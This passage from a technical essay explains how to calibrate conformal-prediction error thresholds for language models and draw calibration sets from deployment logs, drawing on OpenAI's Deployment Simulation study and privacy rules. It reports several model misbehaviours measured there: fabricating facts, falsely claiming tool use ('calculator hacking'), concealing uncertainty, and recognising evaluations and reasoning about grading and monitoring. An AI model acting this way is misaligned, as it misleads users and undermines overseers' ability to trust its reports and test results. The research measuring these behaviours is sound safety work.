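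When the calibration cases are drawn independently from one source and the new case independently from another, the loss can't exceed the total variation distance between the two sources. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because this distance stays the same. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, also replace total variation with a form of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This compares only the shares of scores that fall between two cut-offs, so it never exceeds total variation and is often smaller. But they call the practical use of such corrections in conformal prediction "debatable".

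The distance also depends on how one describes the questions. The figure of 0.4 comes from comparing only three topics. Whole prompts are much easier to tell apart, because every FActScore prompt uses the same template and hardly any chat message does. For whole prompts, the distance between the two sources is close to 1, so the bound allows every answer to be wrong.

Barber and colleagues stress that the distance between scores matters, not the distance between raw cases. The distance between scores can be far smaller, because a score reduces each case to one number. If people type without capital letters and the model handles such questions equally well, the scores look the same even though the prompts look different. But to measure the distance between scores on real traffic, a developer needs correct labels for answers to real questions, and could use those labels to count the errors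 directly.

A bound that adds a fixed amount to the error rate is especially unhelpful when the target is strict. With a target of 1 percent, a distance of 0.02 allows an error rate of 3 percent. The density ratio gives a bound that multiplies the error rate instead, so it shrinks with the target. No kind of question in the example is more than four times as common in traffic as in calibration, so the error rate can be at most four times as high, or 38.4 percent. This bound does not hold if users ask a kind of question that the calibration set lacks.

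Measured coverage usually falls much less than these bounds allow. *C-GRPO* (2026), which introduces a training method that uses conformal thresholds, tested a total variation bound on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The researchers calibrated on GSM8K with a coverage target of 88 percent, then measured coverage on other datasets. Even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, coverage stayed well above the minimum set by the bound, so the bound was safe but predicted poorly how much coverage would actually fall.

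### Measured losses outside the laboratory split

Barber and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on two sets of real data, neither involving a language model. In one experiment, they predicted how much electricity would pass between two Australian states, using prices and demand from 3,444 points in time. Intervals meant to cover 90 percent of outcomes covered 85.2 percent. When the researchers shuffled the same records into random order and applied the same method, coverage rose to 89.9 percent, so the loss came from changes over time.

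The other experiment is closer to the problem of a curated calibration set. The researchers predicted how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in American counties. They fitted and calibrated the method on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, then applied it to 1,957 counties elsewhere. The Eastern counties were convenient because they report their results early, just as exam questions are convenient for calibration because they come with answers. In the other counties, the prediction intervals contained the true value 74.3 percent of the time, so they missed about two and a half times as often as intended.

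A change in subject matter can cause similar trouble for language models. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) used MMLU questions to compare standard conformal prediction with a version adjusted for domain shift. When the calibration and test questions came from different domains, the standard version had consistently worse coverage than the adjusted one.

### Calibrating on another model's answers

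Chen and colleagues tested what happens to factuality filtering when the calibration answers come from a different model. They had three small open-weight models answer questions from FActScore, MATH and Natural Questions. For each model they compared two calibration sets:

- 50 items that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled, with claims that GPT-4 had written
- 50 questions drawn at random from the same pool as the test questions, with claims that the tested model had written

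With the GPT-4 items, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the model in the main experiment, the drop was largest on MATH. For SmolLM2-360M, the smallest model, factuality fell below the target most clearly on MATH and Natural Questions.

With 50 calibration questions and a 90 percent target, the Beta formula gives coverage a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, even when the calibration and test questions come from the same distribution. A shortfall of a few points in one comparison could therefore be due to chance, but the large drop on MATH and the repeated failures across models are harder to explain that way.

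Chen and colleagues tested entailment-based scorers, which use a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another. With Qwen3-4B, some of these scorers kept factuality near the target despite the mismatch, but only by deleting many more true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B, the same scorers did not preserve the guarantee. A developer therefore can't assume that a scorer that handles a mismatch with one model will handle it with another.

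The two calibration sets differ in their questions, in which model wrote the claims, and in who labelled them. The results therefore show the combined effect of reusing somebody else's calibration set, not the effect of the questions alone. GPT-4 and the small open-weight model that wrote the other claims make different mistakes, and a confidence score may separate one model's true and false claims better than the other's. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, while gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers must collect calibration data with the same answering model and scorer that they will deploy.

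### Planting false claims

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues changed the answers but not the questions. They replaced some of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. To make the false claims convincing, they asked the language model whether it might have produced each one, and rewrote any for which it answered no. They planted no false claims in the calibration set.

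Factuality fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose from zero to 10, 25 and 50 percent. On MATH, it dropped quickly even at 10 percent, perhaps because changing one number is enough to make a mathematical claim false. Because the guarantee covers whole answers, an answer fails if a single planted claim gets past the filter.

This is a harsher test than covariate shift because the planted claims are designed to cause scoring errors, and every answer gets worse at once. The closest equivalent in ordinary use may be a system that starts retrieving misleading documents and repeating their claims.

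Chen and colleagues then tried to prepare for the false claims by planting some in the calibration set as well. They kept the rate in the test answers at 25 percent:

| Planted claims in calibration | Factuality on test answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | Still far below the target |
| 25% | Back at the target |
| 50% | At or above the target, with stricter filtering |

Even at the matching rate, the repair substantially reduced the share of answers that kept at least one claim, and the drop was steep on MATH. The scores could not separate the planted claims from the true ones, so removing enough false claims required raising the threshold until many answers were empty. Because an empty answer counts as correct, the repair would have looked successful if judged by factuality alone.

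### The same questions under different serving settings

Coverage can collapse even when the questions and the model stay exactly the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the inference configuration, meaning the settings under which a model runs. They varied two of these settings:

- **Numerical precision.** Operators often store a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. The study used 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions.
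- **Temperature.** This setting controls how sharply a model favours its likeliest words. The study used 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, with lower values giving sharper preferences.

Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small models on four tasks with fixed lists of possible answers, for a total of twelve configurations. For each configuration they computed a split conformal threshold with a 90 percent target, using the score described earlier, one minus the probability of the true label. They then applied every threshold to models running in 4-bit precision at temperature 0.5.

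| Task | Matching settings | Mismatched settings, average | Mismatched settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: difficult exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA: everyday reasoning | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14: sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions: requests to a phone | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

All figures are coverage, averaged over the eight models. The last column uses each model's worst calibration setting. On MMLU-Pro, the average mismatch raised the rate of missed answers from about 10 percent to 36 percent, a bigger change than in the invented chatbot example when law questions quadrupled. The lowest coverage for any single model was 44.3 percent, for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

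Doula and Mühlhäuser don't fully explain this, but temperature may explain it. On a question with ten options, a model at a high temperature spreads its probability widely, and the threshold may have to keep every option with a probability of at least 5 percent. At a low temperature, the same model might put 91 percent on its top option and 1 percent on each of the others. The old threshold then keeps only the top option, so the answer set misses the right answer whenever that option is wrong. The answer sets on MMLU-Pro fit this account, averaging about seven options with matching settings and four with mismatched ones.

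The low serving temperature accounts for much of the loss in coverage. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit precision but averaged over all four serving temperatures, average coverage under mismatch on MMLU-Pro was 84.2 percent. When they kept the temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three precisions, it was 64.8 percent. Two other conformal scores were often more conservative but did not eliminate the loss.

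Calibrating on all twelve configurations at once did not solve the problem either. At the 4-bit, low-temperature setting, the pooled threshold covered only 68.6 percent of MMLU-Pro answers. The pooled guarantee again holds only on average, here over a fixed mix of settings.

A more cautious developer can calibrate for each configuration separately and use the highest threshold. This restored coverage almost everywhere but made the answer sets larger. On MMLU-Pro, the sets contained about nine of the ten or so options, averaged over all the serving temperatures, so a user would learn almost nothing from them.

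The losses may well be smaller for a large chatbot, because the models in this audit had at most about 7 billion parameters and a commercial service would rarely run at a temperature of 2.0. The tasks also had fixed answers, so the audit doesn't measure the effect on factuality filtering. But a filter that scores a claim by counting how many resampled answers repeat it would probably have a similar problem. At a lower temperature, the samples are more alike, so a false claim gets a higher score.

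A developer could draw a perfect random sample of user prompts, generate answers on a test server with slightly different settings, and still set the wrong threshold. A representative calibration set must match the system users interact with as well as their prompts. This requires recording the model version, precision, temperature, system prompt and tools used for every calibration answer, and generating new answers when any of them changes.

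### Mismatches that do little harm

Some mismatches have little effect. On MobileActions, the average loss was under half a percentage point. Coverage still fell below the target for six of the eight models under the worst calibration setting, but mostly by only a few points.

A mismatch can also make a threshold too cautious. On DBPedia-14, Qwen2.5-7B running in 4-bit precision at temperature 0.5 had an average coverage of 94.6 percent with thresholds from other configurations. Users would see fewer errors than promised, but also some unnecessary options.

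Barber and colleagues prove that a small departure from exchangeability can raise or lower coverage only slightly, but add that predicting the direction requires further assumptions. Coverage falls if outcomes become harder to predict after calibration and rises if they become easier.

A harmless result at one setting does not carry over to others. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that the mismatched coverage of the same Qwen model on the same task averaged 56.7 percent across all four serving temperatures, and 22.0 percent with the worst calibration setting for each temperature. The threshold would have seemed cautious to a developer who had checked only temperature 0.5.

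## Drawing a calibration set from deployment logs

The most direct way to get a calibration set that matches both the users' prompts and the live system is to draw it from deployment logs, the stored part of user traffic. This takes seven steps:

1. Name the product and the period that the guarantee should cover.
2. List the logged items that could enter the sample. This list is the sampling frame.
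3. Decide whether messages, conversations or users should have equal chances, and draw at random.
4. Keep everything that came before the sampled message in its conversation, and remove everything after it.
5. Discard the old answer and generate a new one with the system that users will get.
6. Label the new answers as correct or incorrect.
7. Set the threshold.

The best-documented case of sampling from logs is Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI uses to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release, for example by lying about a tool. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its forecasts with what happened. The method sets no conformal threshold, but it goes through the first six steps, with labels for misbehaviour instead of correctness, so its errors show what can go wrong in those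 steps.

### The product, the period and the sampling frame

A developer first has to define the source of questions that the guarantee will cover, including the product and the period. The product matters because people bring different requests to ChatGPT and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Williams and colleagues sample from whichever product they want to simulate. The period should be when the threshold will be in use. Since that is in the future, the developer has to sample past weeks and assume that traffic will stay similar.

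The sampling frame is usually smaller than the traffic because privacy settings exclude some users and technical limits exclude more of the data. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them, and they note that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. When OpenAI simulated its coding agent with GPT-6 Astra, it could use only tasks whose files and conversation it could reconstruct.

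The missing items can greatly change the overall error rate. Suppose that 20 percent of messages come with a file and the frame excludes them. A 10 percent error rate on the other messages amounts to 8 percent of all traffic. If every answer about a file were wrong, the overall error rate would be 28 percent. The developer could avoid this problem by limiting the guarantee to messages without files, which the system can recognise as they arrive.

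### Equal chances for messages, conversations or users

A random sample of messages contains mostly the messages of heavy users. In an invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 users:

| Users | Messages each per month | Share of all messages | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heavy users | 210 | 70% | 5% |
| 900 light users | 10 | 30% | 20% |

Suppose 10 percent of users send 70 percent of messages, and the model's error rate is 5 percent on their messages and 20 percent on everyone else's. The error rate over all messages is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percent, which meets a 10 percent target. But if each user counts equally, the average error rate is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5 percent. A developer who promises that at most a tenth of answers are wrong should sample all messages with equal probability. If the promise is meant to hold for a randomly chosen user, the developer should sample users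 first and then one message from each.

Wieczorek (2023), in *Design-based conformal prediction*, makes the same distinction between people and their visits to the doctor. The paper also uses data on 6,153 California schools to measure the effect of ignoring how a sample was drawn. In one simulation, a school's chance of selection was proportional to its enrolment, just as a user's chance of appearing in a sample of messages is proportional to how many they send. Prediction intervals meant to contain the academic performance scores of 80 percent of schools contained about 76 percent. Weighting each school by the inverse of its chance of selection brought coverage back to just over 80 percent. When the intervals were for enrolment, ignoring the weights instead raised coverage to about 94 percent.

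A third option is to sample conversations, which favours messages from short ones. A conversation with one message is as likely to be selected as a conversation with forty, so each message in the long one has a fortieth of the chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes sampling conversations uniformly and regenerating the final answer in each, while Williams and colleagues describe sampling user messages uniformly. A developer has to choose between these methods deliberately, because final messages may be unusual. Some people stop because they have what they need and others because they have given up.

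Messages from the same person also tend to resemble one another. A developer learns less about the next customer from a thousand messages by 50 employees of one firm than from a thousand messages by a thousand people. Wieczorek describes a simple remedy from earlier work on grouped data, keeping one randomly chosen item per group. With one message per user, the sample is exchangeable with a random message from a random new user, and the ordinary rank rule applies. This discards most of the data, so the threshold depends more on which messages happen to be drawn. An alternative repeats the draw many times and combines the results. The proven limit on its error rate is twice the target, although in practice the rate tends to be close to the target.

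For a product with millions of users, a random sample of 1,000 messages will rarely include the same person twice unless a few accounts dominate the traffic. Choosing between sampling messages and sampling users still matters in that case, but the similarity between one person's messages matters much less.

### Keeping the context and replacing the answer

A sampled message keeps its earlier conversation, because a follow-up question may not make sense without it. Later messages have to be removed because they react to the answer in the log. If a user replied "no, it opened in 1889", keeping that reply would give the new model the correction along with the question.

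The developer then replaces the old answer with one generated under the settings that users will get. The confidence score must also be recomputed under those settings. If the score relies on extra answers to the same question, as in factuality filtering, the new system must generate those too.

A model is also less likely to recognise a test built from real prompts than one built from exam questions. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to judge whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 99.9 percent of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and its error rate on the test would then not apply to users, even if the questions were equally hard.

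Once the answers are labeled, the developer applies the rank rule. If part of the sample is needed to tune the confidence score, Wieczorek recommends splitting the sample according to the sampling design. For logs with several messages per user, that means keeping each user's messages in the same part. Otherwise, a question could end up in one part and its rephrasing in the other.

### What Deployment Simulation forecast

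Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of the GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 deployments, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They used only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering.

To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, researchers took prompts that people had sent to GPT-5.2 and had GPT-5.4 answer them. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or unsafe responses to vulnerable users, and nine concerned behaviour such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers froze the forecasts before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved from 7 to 21 days after its release. After the release, they had improved the software that replayed the prompts, so not all of the final forecasts predated the outcome, though all were made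 without knowledge of it.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, puts the median error across the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at 1.5-fold. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. Five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the accuracy varied:

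| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools. It was much less accurate on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall, but it tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

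Fabricated facts are the closest of these behaviours to the errors a factuality guarantee covers, although the category includes only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. The forecast for this category was 2.5 times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts as often as GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate.

The simulation beat this simple assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on the researchers' average score, largely because many rates barely changed between the two models. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was more accurate on eight. This is a real advantage because forecasts matter most when rates change, but 11 behaviours is a small sample.

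The simulation also did better than OpenAI's tests built from difficult conversations. Across three releases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while the tests did so in seven, about as many as guessing would. This supports sampling prompts at random from traffic instead of collecting those on which earlier models failed.

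Random prompts can also expose problems nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed answers would have caught it before release. They consider this limited evidence because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

### Changed prompts and unfaithful replays

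A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the live system. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by having the model answer its own logged prompts again. The model and prompts were the same as in live use, so any difference in rates beyond chance came from the replay. Comparing this run with GPT-5.4's earlier run on GPT-5.2's prompts showed the effect of the prompts alone.

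The replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the replay went wrong mainly because they generated the answers with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Their result fits Doula and Mühlhäuser's finding that a change of settings can ruin a threshold even when the questions stay the same.

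Tools make a faithful replay harder because the world changes. A web search repeated in March may find an article that didn't exist in January, and a coding agent can't safely repeat a command that deletes files. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They tested its realism by showing a judge model the real and the simulated continuation of a task. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, once the imitator could consult:

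- the original conversation
- the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool results
- read-only versions of network services

OpenAI later used this approach to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge picked Astra's simulated work as real 42.6 percent of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 percent for the mix of models that produced the original traffic. Differences between the models may explain part of that gap, but the gap leaves some doubt about whether Astra would behave the same way in live use.

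OpenAI reduces the effect of replay errors by comparing two simulations. In July, it had GPT-5.5 re-answer its own logged ChatGPT prompts and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. It therefore compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would largely cancel. The comparison of Astra with Sol works the same way. Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73, and the ratio can be informative even if both counts are somewhat inaccurate.

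A conformal threshold can't benefit from this cancellation, because it guarantees a particular error rate rather than an improvement over an older model. If a replay understated the error rate by a factor of 1.5, a threshold that seemed to limit errors to 10 percent would allow 15 percent. The effect on a factuality threshold could be smaller or larger, since the behaviours OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4 each occurred in at most about one answer in 300.

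The check on the replay itself does carry over to calibration. A developer can rerun the current system on its own logged prompts and compare the confidence scores with those recorded in live use. This needs no labels, so the sample can be large. If the two sets of scores differ by more than chance allows, the developer should fix the replay before paying for labels. Matching scores don't prove that the replay is faithful, because the replayed answers could still be correct more or less often than the live ones.

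It also helps to keep an old replay pipeline running until its forecasts can be checked. After the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI changed its pipeline so much that it could no longer fairly compare the card's forecasts with what happened.

### Which weeks to sample

A long sampling window covers more kinds of use and evens out seasonal changes, such as those caused by school holidays, but a short, recent window probably better matches what users will ask next. Williams and colleagues chose long windows for their forecasts, but later found reasons to prefer recent data.

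The rate of each behaviour varied from week to week under a single model, and the median variation was larger than the median change between successive models. A new model made the bigger difference only for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during these deployments, so the weekly variation doesn't come from users alone.

The study's GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026 and the measurements of GPT-5.4 began on 12 March, so the forecasts used prompts that were at least 40 days old. More recent prompts might have improved the forecasts. Forecasts from public conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were less accurate, though those conversations also came from different users.

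The most recent full weeks of logs are preferable for a calibration set, with enough of them to cover weekdays and weekends. To check whether the window is recent enough, the developer can set a threshold on the earlier weeks and measure its errors in the last one. A random split would hide drift because it puts data from every week into both halves.

Older labels may still be useful. Lee, Jung and Hong (2026), in *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction*, address a similar problem in an American health survey that measures some outcomes only in certain years. They use old measurements to predict LDL cholesterol levels in today's population, with weights that correct for changes in the population and for the survey's oversampling of minority groups. The method assumes that the relation between a person's characteristics and their cholesterol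 has stayed the same.

A developer with labelled answers from last winter and unlabelled prompts from this month could do something similar, as long as the model and its settings had not changed, but would also have to estimate the weights.

### How many answers to sample

Angelopoulos and Bates's recommendation of about 1,000 calibration cases suits a 10 percent target, but stricter targets need more. To give a finite threshold, the rank rule needs at least 99 cases for a 1 percent target and at least 999 for a 0.1 percent target. Even with 1,000 cases and a 1 percent target, the error rate that users experience has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the target.

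Measuring rare failures requires much larger samples. If a random sample of 100,000 answers contains no cases of a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003 percent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − 0.00003)^100,000, or about 5 percent. If a sample of 1,000 answers contains no cases, the limit is about 0.3 percent. These limits assume that the labels are correct.

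Williams and colleagues searched seven times as many conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but their detection limit was almost the same, at 0.00286 percent, because they required more than seeing one case. They assumed that their audit would find any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour at the limit would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations and would have only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

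OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Language models can grade samples this large, but people can't label them at reasonable cost. A human-labelled calibration set can therefore support an upper limit on the rate of common factual errors, but not on the rate of very rare disasters.

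### Oversampling with design weights

A developer may want more labels for a topic that is rare in traffic but important, such as drug doses. If 5 percent of messages are about drug doses, a simple random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 50 of them, too few to set a reliable separate threshold for the topic. The developer could instead draw 500 messages about drug doses and 500 about everything else.

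Each message then needs a design weight, its topic's share of traffic divided by its share of the sample. For drug doses this is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and for the rest it is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The weights undo the oversampling, but at a cost. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the simple random sample that would be about as precise:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (500 × 0.1² + 500 × 1.9²) ≈ 552

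For a threshold over all traffic, the developer's 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 552 labels from a simple random sample. Almost all of that precision comes from the 500 messages on other topics.

To set a single threshold, one sorts the scores and adds up their weights instead of counting cases. One also includes the new message, with its own weight and, as a precaution, an infinitely high score. If the message isn't about drug doses, the total weight is 1,001.9, and the threshold for a 10 percent target is the score at which the running total reaches 901.7. Wieczorek proves that the guarantee still holds when each draw is independent and every item has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Fixing the number from each topic in advance makes the draws slightly dependent, so the guarantee is only approximate in this example. The system also has to recognise the topic of each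 new message, because the message's weight depends on its topic.

Ignoring the weights can make a system stricter than necessary. In another simulation with the California schools, Wieczorek oversampled schools whose performance was hard to predict. Intervals with an 80 percent target covered 80 percent of schools with weights and about 87.5 percent without them, and the unweighted intervals were almost a fifth wider.

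The developer could also set a separate threshold for each topic. Each group would then have 500 labelled cases and its own guarantee, and the overall guarantee would follow without weights. The coverage for drug doses would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 4 points with 50 cases. Setting separate thresholds is usually the better reason to oversample, because oversampling only makes a single threshold over all traffic less precise.

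Developers can oversample by risk as well as by topic. Williams and colleagues suggest favouring conversations that are more likely to produce misbehaviour, then correcting for the bias, so that rare failures become measurable. OpenAI has announced a method called LASER on its *Alignment Research Blog*. It uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out valuable conversations for safety tests. A sample chosen this way could be used for calibration only if the developer gave every conversation some chance of selection and recorded that chance. If the classifier always skips a kind of question, weighting the sample can't restore it.

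### What past logs cannot show

Deployment logs contain requests made to an older version of the product. If the new version can search a user's email or read medical scans, the logs will contain few requests to do so. The developer can write such requests or collect them from testers, but nobody knows yet how common they will be. The guarantee therefore can't cover the new feature until real requests arrive.

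A better model can change what people ask even without new features. Someone who learns that it can handle tax questions may start asking harder ones. Williams and colleagues found that changes in prompts caused only moderate errors across the releases they studied, which were all successive versions of GPT-5 Thinking in the same product. They warn against treating this as evidence that errors would stay moderate after a sudden change in what a model can do. OpenAI noticed a change in its own employees' coding traffic between the simulations for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, when the later simulation showed more reasoning about grading and monitoring.

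Conversations also depend on the answers people get. In a replay, the old model wrote all the earlier answers and the new model writes only the last. If the old model gave a wrong date in its second answer, the new model has to deal with that mistake when it writes the fourth. In live use, it would deal with its own mistakes instead. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but they were estimating rates of misbehaviour, and factual errors may accumulate differently over a conversation.

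The abstention threshold can change the traffic. When a system starts to reply "I don't know", some users will rephrase the question and others will break it into smaller parts. These follow-ups are missing from the logs of a system that always answered, and they are likely to be harder than average because they come from questions on which the model had low confidence.

A threshold based on old logs is provisional when a new system launches. The developer can draw a fresh sample after release, label the answers and set the threshold again. OpenAI's measurements for GPT-5.4 began a week after launch and took two weeks. On a similar schedule, the provisional threshold would stay in use for three weeks plus the time needed for labelling.

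## Consent, privacy and retention limits on using logs

Privacy rules exclude some conversations before a developer draws a sample. For their ChatGPT experiments, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. They left out Temporary Chats, which do not appear in a user's history, and conversations by OpenAI employees, as well as the conversations with file attachments mentioned earlier. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, the interface other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

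Some of these gaps don't matter if the guarantee is limited to a named product. A guarantee about ChatGPT for individuals doesn't need data from Enterprise or the API. But it would normally cover people who opt out or use temporary chats, because they use that same product.

### How far the unseen traffic can move the error rate

Suppose a developer can sample 70 percent of a product's traffic and finds an error rate of 10 percent there. If u is the error rate on the other 30 percent, the rate over all traffic is

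0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × u = 7 + 0.3u percent

If u can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, the overall rate lies between 7 and 37 percent. To claim an overall rate of at most 15 percent, the developer needs u to be at most 8 / 0.3, or about 27 percent, which is 2.7 times the error rate on the traffic the developer can see.

A larger sample doesn't narrow this range, because every extra case comes from the same 70 percent. A stricter threshold helps only a little, because the overall rate could still be 30 percent even if the threshold removed every error from the visible traffic. To support the 15 percent claim without assuming anything about the rest, the developer would have to sample from at least 94.4 percent of traffic.

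Each user's privacy setting is available when a message arrives, so the developer could limit the guarantee to people who share their data. The guarantee would then be sound, but users who opted out would lose it. The developer could instead apply a stricter threshold to those users. This would probably reduce errors in the answers they receive, but the developer could not measure by how much without labelled answers from their conversations.

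### Evidence about people outside the sample

The extremes of 0 and 100 percent are implausible, and fairly weak evidence can rule them out. The invented chatbot described earlier had error rates of 6 percent on general knowledge, 12 percent on health and 30 percent on law. If the unseen users ask only these kinds of question, and the model is as accurate on each kind for them as for other users, u can't exceed 30 percent and the overall rate can't exceed 16 percent. If the developer also knows that the unseen traffic is 20 percent general knowledge, 40 percent health and 40 percent law, u is 18 percent and the overall rate is 12.4 percent.

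The weak point is the assumption that the model does equally well on both groups' questions. People may use temporary chats to ask about an illness, a legal dispute or a problem at work that they don't want in their history, and such questions may be harder than others on the same topic. But some people probably use temporary chats for trivial one-off questions, which would be easier, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

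Temporary chats can differ from other chats in how the system is set up, as well as in the questions users ask. OpenAI lets users choose whether a temporary chat draws on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. Turning these off gives the model less context, which may change how often it answers the same questions correctly.

The most direct evidence would come from asking a random sample of opted-out users to release one conversation each for testing. The share who agree matters more than the number asked. Suppose 20 percent agree and the model's error rate on their conversations is 12 percent. In the worst case, the model fails on every conversation from the other 80 percent, so u is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 100 = 82.4 percent, and the upper limit on overall error falls only from 37 to about 32 percent. If 80 percent agreed, it would fall to about 16 percent. The users who refuse are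 also likely to have the most sensitive conversations.

User feedback is a poor substitute for logs from people who have opted out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training. But people choose which answers to rate, and may do so mostly when an answer is very good or very bad. Donated public conversations have a similar problem because they come from people willing to share.

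### Providers' terms in late 2026

The main providers differ in what they keep and for how long. The table draws on OpenAI's help page and API documentation, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and Anthropic's pages *How long do you store my data?* and *Covered Models*.

| Product and setting | Use for improving models | How long the company keeps conversations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions |
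| ChatGPT, temporary chat | No | Up to 30 days, for safety |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs by default; approved customers can have zero retention |
| Gemini, activity setting on | Yes | 18 months by default; up to three years after human review |
| Gemini, activity off or temporary chat | No, unless the user sends feedback | 72 hours |
| Claude, personal account with training allowed | Yes, except Incognito chats | Up to five years, without identifying details |
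| Claude Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2, business use | Only with permission | At least 30 days by default; eligible customers can temporarily have zero retention on Fable |

A company that stores a conversation may not be free to use it for calibration. OpenAI keeps its API logs to detect abuse. Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention minimum for the same reason, and denies in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it wanted the data for training. It's debatable whether an opt-out from training also covers setting a threshold, since that isn't the same as training a model. OpenAI took the cautious view in its simulation study and excluded everyone who had opted out.

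Human labellers are also not allowed to read some retained data. Under one arrangement for API customers, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Software could still score and label these conversations, but nobody could read them to check the labels.

A change in terms can alter the sample even if the traffic stays the same. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), from an archive that tracks such terms, records one example. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on conversations from people who had opted in. Afterwards, it could use those of anyone who hadn't opted out, but only new or resumed chats (Anthropic, 2025). A calibration set that spans such a change mixes two groups of people, and a jump in its error rate may reflect whose conversations were included rather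 than a change in the model.

### What European law allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts reuse of conversations in three ways that matter here:

- **Purpose limitation.** A company has to state why it collects personal data, and may reuse the data only for compatible purposes.
- **Data minimisation.** It may process only what the purpose requires.
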